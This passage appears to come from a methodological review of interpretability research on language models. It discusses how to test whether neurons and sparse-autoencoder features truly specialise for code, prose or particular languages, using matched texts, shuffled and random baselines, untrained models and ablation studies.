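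The comparison rules out the explanation that the neuron detects "return" wherever it occurs, but the tokens before "return" still differ. Go programs very often check for an error and return immediately if there is one, so the neuron could be responding to error handling in the preceding line. One could test this by comparing only occurrences of "return" that follow an opening brace and a line break, excluding error checks. Choosing the tokens with the largest differences also exaggerates the typical difference. A fairer summary would be the difference in activation on the same token, averaged over all the tokens that Go shares with other languages.

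An even better test would use an identical snippet and change only the text before it. The snippet could be a few lines that are valid in both C and Java, placed once after the start of a C file and once after the start of a Java file. Any difference in a unit's activation on the snippet must then come from the earlier text, though it would still be unclear which property of that text caused it.

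### Parallel translations

For natural languages, researchers can hold the content constant by using translations. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, took 100 sentences in ten languages from Flores-200, a collection of parallel translations. They ran them through two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the activations of sparse-autoencoder features. If $\mu_s^L$ is the mean activation of feature $s$ in language $L$, their monolingualism score is

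$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L}\mu_s^I,$$

where $K$ is the number of languages. In most languages, the top feature scored much higher than the next few.

Since the sentences have the same meaning in every language, a feature for their topic should score near zero. But almost every token changes, so the design doesn't reduce composition effects. A feature that detects the Spanish word "de" could get a high score for Spanish.

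A feature can also score high for one language while responding to others. Suppose a feature's mean activation is 9 on French, 9 on Spanish and 0 on the other eight languages. The average over the nine languages other than French is 1, so the feature's score for French is 8, compared with 9 if it were inactive on Spanish. This happens in Gemma 2 2B, where in six layers the feature that ranked second for French was also one of the top two for Spanish.

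Deng and colleagues compared the top four features for each language with one randomly chosen feature, whose score was too small to see on their chart. This is a weak comparison, because the highest of thousands of scores would exceed a typical one even if no feature had anything to do with language.

Their most useful experiment for separating the effects of tokens and context uses mixed-language text. They had GPT-4o write five short sentences in each language, all ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. They then measured the features' activations on the noun alone and after the sentence. The Spanish features were weakly active on French and Korean nouns alone, and more active when the nouns followed a Spanish sentence. They were still less active than on a Spanish noun in the same place. The French and Korean features became less active when the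 Spanish sentence was added. Both changes were greater in deeper layers, where the model has combined more information from earlier tokens.

This is good evidence of a within-token effect, but it comes from only a few sentences. Comparing a noun on its own with one at the end of a sentence also changes the noun's position and adds context. Having more context could explain part of either change, but it can't easily explain why the Spanish features rose while the French and Korean ones fell. Comparing the French noun after a Spanish sentence with the same noun after a German one would keep its position about the same.

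The same design would work for text types. A word such as "table" or "return" could follow a passage from a recipe, a database manual or a novel, with the passages cut to equal length.

### One word in slang and literal use

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used words that have both an ordinary and a slang meaning, such as "fire" for a blaze and as praise for a film. They collected 8,621 uses of 163 such words in English, Hebrew and Russian, and took most of the literal examples from the same sources as the slang. GPT-4o-mini labelled the uses that had no label already. The researchers recorded the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model trained to follow instructions, at the word's position. They scored each feature as the share of slang tokens on which it was active minus the share of literal tokens on which it was active.

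In layer 20, the feature with the highest score in English was active on 59.9 percent of slang tokens and 7.8 percent of literal ones. Most high-scoring features scored high in only one language, but nine features in layer 9 and ten features in layer 20 were among the top 100 in all three languages. When the researchers shuffled the labels within each language 10,000 times, the three lists shared an average of 0.74 features and never more than 7.

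The study controls for vocabulary less strictly than it appears to. Kialy and colleagues calculated each share over all the words in a language together, so the scores can still reflect differences in vocabulary if some words are slang more often than others. The most common Hebrew word made up 26.6 percent of the slang examples. If it made up only 5 percent of the literal ones, a feature that detected this word in any sense would score about 21.6 percentage points, close to the highest Hebrew score in layer 20, which was 22.1. Shuffling the labels across all words doesn't test for this, because it also breaks any link between particular words and slang. Calculating the score for each word separately and then averaging would fix the problem, as would shuffling labels only among uses of the same word.

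Composition is unlikely to explain the strongest results, however. One of the ten shared features in layer 20 was active on 40.7 percent of English slang tokens and 1.0 percent of literal ones. No English word made up more than 5.7 percent of the slang examples, and the five most common together made up only 22.6 percent, so the feature must have been active on at least a dozen different words. It was also active on 43.0 percent of Russian slang tokens, so it cannot be a detector for a single word.

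Differences in meaning remain a source of uncertainty. Calling a film "fire" is informal, but it also expresses enthusiasm and refers to a film. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the slang and literal uses can differ in meaning, topic, emotion and social stance. They doubt that register can be fully separated from these, since speakers express informality partly through what they choose to say.

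They also added the shared features' directions to the model's activations while it generated text. The more they added, the less formal the text became, in the three original languages and six others (the correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.51). In English and German, adding randomly chosen features had almost no consistent effect. But nearly all of the 20 prompts invite an opinion about things like a film, a concert or a cup of coffee. A direction that represented enthusiasm might also make such opinions sound more casual. Prompts asking for bus directions or washing machine instructions would leave less room for enthusiasm.

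### Comments, commented-out code and rewrites

A file of code usually contains English comments by the same author about the same program. Comparing comments with code in one file therefore removes many of the differences between code from GitHub and prose from books. Gurnee and colleagues found code neurons that are inactive in comments. These neurons are probably not responding just to the file's origin or subject, although the paper does not give activation rates.

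On its own, inactivity in comments can't distinguish a neuron that responds to code tokens from one that tracks whether the current line is part of the program. Programmers often disable a line by turning it into a comment, and many programs contain English sentences in quotation marks, such as error messages. These make it possible to vary the tokens and their role separately:

| | Part of the program | Inside a comment |
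|---|---|---|
| Code tokens | ordinary code | disabled code |
| English words | error messages | ordinary comments |

A neuron that responds to code tokens should be active across the top row, and one that tracks the comment marker should be active down the left column. A neuron that is active only on ordinary code depends on both the tokens and the marker.

For prose genres, the closest equivalent to a parallel translation would be the same facts written in two genres, such as a burglary described in a police report and in a short story. News articles and the readers' comments on them, which van der Wees and colleagues used for translation, match the topic but not the facts. Matched rewrites would keep researchers from mistaking a unit that responds to burglaries for one that responds to crime fiction. Researchers would still need to split the results by token, because stories and reports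 differ in tense, pronouns and the amount of dialogue, and matched rewrites would not remove these composition effects.

A language model could produce the rewrites in large numbers, but if the police reports are real and a model wrote the stories, a unit might respond to the model's style or to how predictable its writing is, rather than to the genre. Having the same model write both versions from a plain list of facts would mostly avoid this.

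### Shuffled and inserted tokens

Shuffling the tokens within each document destroys their order but leaves every $q(v)$ unchanged. If a unit's average activation is the same on shuffled and real code, and also on shuffled and real prose, the mix of tokens is enough to produce the difference between code and prose. If the difference disappears after shuffling, the unit depends on the order of the tokens.

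Shuffling also makes text very unpredictable, so a unit that responds to surprising tokens would become more active on shuffled code for that reason alone. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe earlier work that found units for language with a related contrast, comparing sentences with lists of non-words. That contrast changes the tokens as well as their order, and non-words are as unpredictable as shuffled text.

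An experiment by Kryvosheieva and colleagues suggests that this concern is realistic. They selected the 1 percent of units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, for several kinds of grammatical agreement. As a control, they replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar correct. They then selected the units that best separated the original sentences from the altered ones.

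These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33 percent. Different kinds of agreement overlapped with one another by 15 to 23 percent, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly capture grammar. But agreement overlapped with other grammatical phenomena by only 6 to 8 percent, less than with the change of words. This may be because some of the units respond to unexpected words, whether or not the problem is grammatical. Comparing tokens to which the model had assigned similar probabilities could test this, and would work equally well for code and prose.

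Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text disturbs it less than shuffling does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used this method to test features that appeared to respond to reasoning. For each combination of model and layer, the researchers took the top 100 candidate features, inserted each feature's most activating tokens into text without reasoning, and measured the change in activation. Most features became substantially more active, and only a minority still appeared to depend on context. The average increase ranged from 0.52 to 1.47 standard deviations across the combinations.

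The equivalent test for a supposed code feature is to put braces and semicolons into a passage from a novel. A large increase would show that these tokens alone can raise the feature's activation, but not that they account for all of its activation on real code, because the feature could also respond to their context. Comparing its activation on the inserted braces with its activation on braces in real programs would show how much the context adds.

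## Random, shuffled and untrained baselines

A unit's score is hard to interpret without knowing what an unspecialised unit would score. In Gurnee and colleagues' probing experiments, randomly chosen neurons had an average F1 of 0.57 and the best neurons had 0.83, so only the difference of 0.26 could come from specialisation.

There are several ways for a unit to score well without being specialised, and each calls for its own baseline:

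| Rival explanation | Baseline | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The score is due to chance | Labels shuffled between documents | Share of shuffles that score at least as high |
| Any two samples differ this much | One text type split in two | Real difference next to the differences between halves |
| The probe does the work | A control task with arbitrary labels | Accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control |
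| Any units would do | Random units, matched by layer and activity | Percentile of the selected units among the random sets |
| Architecture and token statistics are enough | The same model with random weights | Trained and untrained scores side by side |
| The unit is active on anything | Sequences of random tokens | Activation rate on random tokens next to the rate on each text type |

### Shuffled labels and split samples

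Shuffling the labels between whole documents breaks any link between activations and text type and leaves everything else intact. The researcher recomputes the score after each shuffle and reports

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B},$$

where $B$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ the number that scored at least as high as the real labels. For a unit picked from many candidates, the comparison is with the highest score in each shuffle, as in Knauer and colleagues' test. A low $p$ rules out chance and nothing more. A neuron that responds only to semicolons would pass easily.

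To measure sampling noise, a researcher can divide the code documents at random into two halves, treat one half as prose, and repeat the whole selection procedure. This gives an estimate of how far chance alone can raise the top unit's score. Unlike the earlier estimate, it doesn't assume that units are independent. Real units are correlated, which usually lowers the maximum score.

Splitting code by source, for instance into GitHub files and textbook code, is also useful. If a unit's activation differs by 0.8 standard deviations between these two kinds of code and by 1.0 between code and prose, a change of source alone produces a difference almost as large as the supposed effect of text type.

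### Control tasks

A probe with many inputs can learn a task by itself, even if the model does not represent the property being probed. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In one experiment, the real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised which word goes with which tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. Selectivity in this sense is a property of the probe, not of a unit.

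A baseline with shuffled labels can't detect this kind of memorisation. The labels follow no rule, so even a powerful probe stays at chance accuracy on new documents.

Text-type labels belong to documents, so the nearest equivalent is to give each repository, book or website a random label shared by all its documents. A probe that predicts these labels for new documents from the same sources has learned to recognise the sources. This risk grows with the number of units the probe uses. A threshold on one neuron can memorise very little, but a linear probe on 500 neurons can fit almost any labelling of 501 documents.

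### Random sets of neurons

Suppose a researcher selects 200 neurons and finds that a probe on them identifies code. To check whether any 200 neurons would have worked as well, the researcher draws several hundred random sets and trains the same probe on each. Each random set has the same number of neurons in each layer as the original set, and similar activation rates. Without similar activation rates, a random set might be full of dead neurons, which are common in the early layers of the OPT models, and would be too easy to beat.

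Two studies from 2026 made this comparison for hallucination, meaning false answers that a model presents as fact. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, tried to predict from neurons at the end of a question whether the model was about to answer falsely. They scored each neuron by how much its average activation differed between questions the model went on to answer truthfully and questions it answered falsely, weighted by the length of its output vector. They then gave a linear probe several thousand neurons and computed the AUC on held-out questions:

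| Neurons given to the probe | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Lowest-scoring | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Low-scoring, but with variable activations | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Random (mean of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |

The conclusion here depends on the baseline, because the selected neurons look special compared with the lowest-scoring neurons but have no advantage over random ones. One likely reason is that the selected neurons are less varied than a random set. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suspect that many of the top neurons in later layers carry the same information.

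Selection did help with small sets. For set sizes from 4 to 256 neurons, Derogar Odolou and colleagues drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons per layer as the selected set. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in all three models, most clearly at the smallest sizes. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they beat it only up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and never in Qwen.

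In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found much the same with medical questions. They tested three medical models and one general model, drawing neurons from a single layer of 11,008 or 14,336 in each. Selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets smaller than about 50, and the advantage was gone by about 300. Random sets of 500 neurons came within 0.007 of the best probe in every model and beat a probe on the whole layer. Changing the selected neurons' activations shifted the models' outputs slightly more than changing those of random neurons (0.012 against 0.008), but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

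These results may owe more to text type than to hallucination. The questions came from four collections, and the error rates differed enormously between them. Meditron, one of the medical models, answered falsely on 74 percent of questions from US medical licensing exams but on only 5 percent of a set that a program had generated from research papers. The overall error rates that Vankadaru and colleagues report match the four collections pooled together. From their counts, we can work out the AUC of a classifier that knows only which collection a question came from and ranks it by that collection's error rate:

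| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Collection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

In the three medical models, a probe could get most of its score just by recognising the kind of question. Results within single collections also suggest this. A probe trained and tested only on the licensing exams reached an AUC of only 0.58 for Meditron. Llama is the exception, at 0.785 on the same exams.

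If so, random neurons were good at distinguishing exam questions from questions about research papers, which is a difference in text type. That would not be surprising. Text types differ in so many tokens that a typical neuron has at least a slight preference, and slight preferences add up. Suppose each neuron's document average differs between code and prose by $\delta = 0.3$ standard deviations, with normal distributions of equal width. One neuron then has an AUC of

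$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt 2}\right) = 0.58,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $k$ independent neurons, the difference grows to $\delta\sqrt{k}$, so 25 neurons reach 0.86 and 100 reach 0.98. Real neurons are correlated and would need larger sets, but a layer has thousands to draw from.

A probe on hundreds of neurons that identifies code almost perfectly is not evidence of code neurons. Plotting the probe's score against the number of neurons, with random sets of neurons on the same chart, is more informative. For a single neuron, the researcher can report its rank among all neurons in the layer instead of drawing random ones. If 2,000 neurons in the layer have an AUC above 0.95 for code against prose, a neuron with 0.96 is not unusual.

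### Untrained models

A model with random weights has the same architecture as the trained model and reads the same tokens. If its units separate code from prose as well as the trained model's units do, the separation can be explained without anything the trained model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this baseline to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

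- the trained model
- the same model as it was before training
- two versions in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights, one of which kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- a control in which a token got a new random vector every time it occurred

A language model then wrote explanations for 100 features per autoencoder. To score an explanation, the model judged whether the tokens marked in passages were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

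The features themselves were quite different. In the random versions, they tended to be active on only one or a few tokens. One was active on "trainers", one on "Fest" and another on "tasks". A random vector for "trainers" is still the same every time the word occurs, and the residual stream carries it from layer to layer, where an autoencoder can find it. The control removed this consistency across occurrences.

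The explanations for the random models are arguably correct, since a feature that is active on "trainers" does respond to it, and a random network does carry information about its tokens. Heap and colleagues accept this. They suggest that the autoencoders may be faithfully capturing the simple computation that a random network performs, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

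An untrained model could easily have features for an opening brace or for "def", and each would separate code from prose through a pure composition effect. It can also have within-token effects. When an attention head's random weights are small, it spreads its attention almost evenly, so it adds something like an average of the earlier tokens to the current position. The same "return" would then produce different activations after a page of code than after a page of prose, although no head has learned to detect code. It is therefore best to compute both effects in the untrained model too and compare each with its counterpart in the trained model. The comparison is fairer if the random weights are on the same scale as the trained ones, because weights before training can be much smaller or larger.

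Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguished trained models from random ones. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of how its total activation was distributed across different tokens in its top examples. This entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. In the largest model, only the trained version had features that were active on many different tokens and had high explanation scores. A supposed code feature that is active on "import", indentation and closing brackets would be harder to explain by random weights than one that is active only on "import".

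Trained models have also clearly beaten random ones in some earlier work. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, in which automated scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders recovered meaningful structure from chess games much better when the model was trained. Heap and colleagues point out that rare words are closely tied to particular meanings, while a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. It also depends on the positions of several pieces, which no single token reveals. Code and prose are more like rare words because their tokens alone distinguish them, so we should expect an untrained model to be a hard baseline to beat for text types.

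### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder, to test whether the autoencoder has to learn its features to score well. They fixed the encoder vectors $e_j$, which determine when a feature is active, at random values in one version, and the decoder vectors $d_j$ in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder vectors could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

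The table gives results for one type of autoencoder with 73,728 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is for the single best feature per concept, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
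|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for automated explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. This conclusion slightly overstates how well the baselines do, because the probing and editing figures come from different baselines and no single baseline does well on every measure. Across two models and several layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

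The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its vectors have practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with any given true feature. But a unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore align the soft-frozen vectors with features much more closely than chance would, so their good scores are weaker evidence against the metrics than the scores of the fully random versions.

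The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for claims about when a feature is active, because the other two versions can still learn what to respond to. Its best features scored 0.64, beating guessing by about three fifths as much as the trained version's did. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the number of features, since some among tens of thousands will match a concept by luck. The concepts included programming languages, natural languages, sentiment, professions and news topics, but the published scores are averages over all of them. A researcher with a supposed Python feature could run the same test on Python alone, comparing that feature with the best one from an autoencoder that has a random encoder and the same number of features.

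Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions a model uses for a rare text type.

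### Random tokens as input

A feature that is active on every French sentence may simply be active on every sentence. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, used random tokens to filter out such generic features. Their method has four steps:

1. Take about 100 sentences in one language.
2. For each sentence, draw a sequence of about the same length at random from the model's vocabulary.
3. Find the sparse-autoencoder features that are active somewhere in every sentence, and those that are active somewhere in every random sequence.
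4. Keep the features in the first group that are not in the second.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the random sequences activated nearly all of the features that the real sentences did, usually leaving fewer than five per language. The top remaining feature for each language was strongly active on that language and almost inactive on the other four languages compared. The exception was English, whose top feature was barely active on anything.

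Wong and colleagues added the selected features' directions to the model's activations to make it answer in a chosen language. Without the filter, the share of answers in that language fell by a factor of about 18, even after they readjusted the other settings.

The rule in the third step is lenient, however. Suppose a generic feature is active on 10 percent of random tokens and each sequence is 30 tokens long. The feature would be active somewhere in about 96 percent of the sequences, but the chance that it is active in all 100 is only about 1 percent. If it were also active in every real sentence, it would count as specific to the language. Lowering the required share of sequences from 100 to 80 percent would remove the feature, and Wong and colleagues report that the number of selected features is stable at thresholds of 80 percent and above.

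For text types, drawing every token with equal probability causes a bigger problem. A hypothetical neuron that responds only to opening parentheses would be active in practically every long code file, but fewer than 1 percent of random 512-token sequences drawn from a vocabulary of 128,000 would contain that token. The neuron would therefore pass the filter as specific to code. Drawing the random tokens with the frequencies they have in code would fix this, because the random sequences would then contain about as many parentheses as real files. This would test whether code's mix of tokens is enough to activate a unit, rather than whether the unit is active on anything at all.

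### Random orientations in small networks

A random baseline supported the claim of specialisation in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, by Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026). They trained small networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data from 25 clusters. Each cluster had its own centre and its own input direction that determined the correct output. The networks never received the cluster labels.

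A neuron counted as specialised if its weight vector had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the plane formed by one cluster's centre and predictive direction. Depending on the nonlinearity, 16 to 78 percent of the neurons that mattered for the output met this standard. The baseline randomised the orientations of the same neurons' weights separately within the part of the input that identified the cluster and the part that determined the output, keeping the length of the weights in each. This left effectively no specialised neurons, so chance alignment can't explain the result.

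The baseline for activations was weaker. Abedsoltan and colleagues measured what share of a specialised neuron's squared activation came from its own cluster. The average was between 0.44 and 0.95, compared with 0.04 for a neuron equally active on all 25 clusters. That baseline is too low because a neuron whose weights point towards a cluster's centre will be more active there almost automatically. Yet despite this alignment, fewer than half of the specialised neurons got most of their squared activation from their own cluster when the nonlinearity was GELU, which the Pythia models use.

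The artificial data also favoured specialisation, because every cluster followed a different rule. Code and prose share many features, such as matching brackets and repeated names, so a language model benefits less from separate neurons for them. A researcher could run the same kind of test on a language model by randomly reorienting each neuron's input weights and counting how many of the resulting neurons separate code from prose on the model's real activations. At least some probably would, since random directions in BERT yielded patterns as readily as its own coordinates did.

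## Removing units and measuring the damage by text type

A unit can beat all of these baselines without affecting any of the model's predictions. To find out whether the model needs the unit, researchers overwrite its activation, run the model again on the same text and measure how much the loss rises. They call this ablation. For a neuron with activation $a_t$ and output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, replacing $a_t$ with another value $\tilde a_t$ changes the residual stream at that token by $(\tilde a_t - a_t)\,w_{\text{out}}$. The damage to text type $T$ is the rise in its average loss,

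$$\Delta_T = L_T^{\text{ablated}} - L_T^{\text{intact}}.$$

### What to put in place of the activation

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0 at every token. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over some reference text, and resampled ablation copies in the activation that the unit had on a different input. The choice can decide the result. Take a context neuron that outputs 3 on every token of code and 0 on every token of prose:

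| Replacement | Value on code (normally 3) | Value on prose (normally 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over equal amounts of code and prose | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean over code alone | 3 | 3 |
| Activation from another text of the same type | 3 | 0 |
| Activation from a text of the other type | 0 | 3 |

Zeroing this neuron can't raise the loss on prose, because its activation there is already zero. If the loss rises only on code, the researcher has learned that the model uses the neuron on code, but the lack of damage on prose isn't a separate finding.

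Copying in an activation from the same text type doesn't raise the loss on code or prose, however much the model relies on the neuron, because the neuron carries only information about text type, which the copy preserves. Copying from the other text type is more informative because it tests whether the loss on code rises when the signal is missing and whether the loss on prose rises when the signal is falsely present.

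Zero ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. Suppose a neuron outputs about 4 on every token and varies by only 0.1. Training adjusted the later layers to that constant, so zeroing the neuron might greatly worsen the model's predictions even though the neuron carries almost no information about the text. Mean ablation would keep the constant and remove only the variation, but the mean may be a value the unit never takes, like the 1.5 in the table.

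Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, set activations to zero, reasoning that most of them cluster around zero anyway. They also tried compensating for each neuron's mean activation, but this did not work well in early tests on attention layers.

### The damage table

The rise in loss on code after removing some "code units" means little by itself. We also need to know what the same removal does to prose, what removing a set of "prose units" does to both, and what random sets do when they match the selected ones in size, layer and activity. The table gives these numbers for two invented models, as rises in loss per token:

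| Units removed | Model A, code | Model A, prose | Model B, code | Model B, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code set | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Prose set | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Random sets (average) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.032 | 0.020 |

Model A shows a double dissociation. Removing the code set harms code and spares prose, while removing the prose set does the opposite.

In model B, removing the code set also harms code more than prose, by 0.15. This difference is not evidence of specialisation, because the damage to code is 1.6 times the damage to prose whichever units the researcher removes, including random ones. The code set consists of generic units that matter more than the others, though a chart of that row alone could easily suggest specialisation.

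The difference is easiest to see by reading down the columns. Performance on prose drops most in model A when the prose set is removed, but in model B it drops most when the code set is removed (0.25 against 0.10). Comparing within a column also avoids the problem that code and prose have different baseline losses, because every row uses the same text.

To put a number on this, let $\Delta_{C,\text{code}}$ be the damage to code from removing the code set, and so on. Then

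$$R = \frac{\Delta_{C,\text{code}} / \Delta_{C,\text{prose}}}{\Delta_{P,\text{code}} / \Delta_{P,\text{prose}}}$$

is 233 in model A and exactly 1 in model B. Subtracting would be misleading, since $(0.40 - 0.25) - (0.16 - 0.10) = 0.09$ makes model B look slightly specialised. The ratio becomes unstable when one of the rises is close to zero, so it needs a confidence interval, which the researcher can get by resampling whole documents.

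The composition effect can appear in the damage as well as in the activations, and it could explain even model A's result. If the code set contained neurons for brackets and the prose set contained neurons for pronouns, the table would look much the same, even though each neuron worked the same way in both text types. To rule this out, the researcher has to compare the rise in loss at the same token, such as a closing bracket, in code and in prose.

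### Removing single context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues fixed each of their context neurons at zero on every token and measured the loss on each text type. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French by 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Other text types were nearly unaffected.

If the loss on French were 3 per token, a rise of 8 percent would mean that the model gave the correct token about 21 percent less probability than before, which is a large effect for one neuron out of 12,288. In the larger model, the rise of 0.2 percent would mean only 0.6 percent less probability. That model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect is about 40 times smaller. This would fit the larger model spreading the same computation over proportionally more neurons, but two measurements can't establish a trend.

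The lack of damage to other text types is weaker evidence than it appears, because these neurons are already close to zero outside their own context. Fixing them at zero changes little there, as with the invented neuron above. One could instead hold the French neuron at its usual value on French text while the model processes English. If the model then assigned higher probability to French words, later layers would have to be using the neuron's activation as a sign of French.

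Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, give some reason to expect a messier outcome. They held the activations of single concept-selective neurons at a fixed value, which made the model's output worse without bringing up the concept. Adding a direction computed from the whole residual stream did bring up the concept. For example, adding a direction for Paris made a neutral story drift towards the Eiffel Tower.

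### Pruning code away from general text

Pochinkov and Schoots removed neurons in bulk. They wanted a way to make a model forget a skill, and chose programming as the test case. For each neuron $n$ and collection of text $D$, they defined importance as the mean absolute activation, and scored the neuron by a ratio:

$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z(d)|, \qquad \text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}.$$

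Here $z(d)$ is the neuron's activation at token $d$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The text to forget was code from GitHub, and the text to retain was the Pile without its GitHub subset. At each step the researchers removed the 2 percent of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, then recalculated all scores in the damaged model. After 50 steps no neurons were left.

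In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model tested, next-token prediction accuracy on code had fallen by about 35 percent when accuracy on the general text of the Pile had fallen by 5 percent, and by around 80 percent when accuracy on the Pile had fallen by 20 percent. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, rose 64-fold on code while it doubled on the Pile. The loss therefore rose by 4.2 on code and 0.7 on the Pile, a sixfold difference.

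To compare models, they reported the largest gap between the two falls in accuracy at any of the 50 steps:

| Neurons removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Removing whole heads was less selective than removing neurons. On a different measure of accuracy, the largest gap in Pythia was 18.9 for heads, compared with 37.4 for attention neurons (single coordinates of a head's output) and 38.7 for feed-forward neurons. Each figure is the highest of many steps, so random removal also produces a gap above zero. When Pochinkov and Schoots tried the reverse, removing general text while keeping code, some ways of selecting attention neurons did worse than random selection.

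Pythia's feed-forward neurons were the hardest to separate. Pythia is also the only one of the four models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make models more redundant and their neurons therefore harder to separate. They now suggest that it makes neurons more specialised. But the four models also had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

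The main difficulty is that the score uses only activations. The imaginary neuron that responds to every opening parenthesis has a mean activation of 0.10 on code and 0.01 on prose, so its score is about 10 and the procedure would remove it early. Some of the lost accuracy on code may come from removing neurons like this, which have the same function in prose but activate less often there. Pochinkov and Schoots found that Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from the Pile. Shared tokens could explain part of this, but so could shared knowledge of programming. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out as code.

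### Removing the neurons for one programming language

Kargaran and colleagues zeroed the roughly 400 neurons they had selected for each language and measured the change in perplexity on all twelve languages. Perplexity rose mainly on the intended language and hardly changed on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing larger sets mostly widened this difference, though less so for Java and C#. In CodeLlama-7B, removing more than 12,500 neurons (about 3.5 percent of those in its feed-forward layers) sometimes harmed other languages more than the intended one.

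They connect this to the top-layer neurons they had selected for only one programming language. Llama-3.1-8B had more of these than CodeLlama. When a model has few such neurons, removing the neurons selected for one language mostly removes neurons that other languages also use.

The way damage is measured may help explain why only the English neurons were clearly effective in CodeLlama. Suppose a removal adds 0.1 to the loss on both code and English. If perplexity starts at 2 on code and 8 on English, it rises by 0.21 on code and 0.84 on English. Comparing absolute changes in perplexity would make the damage to English look four times as large.

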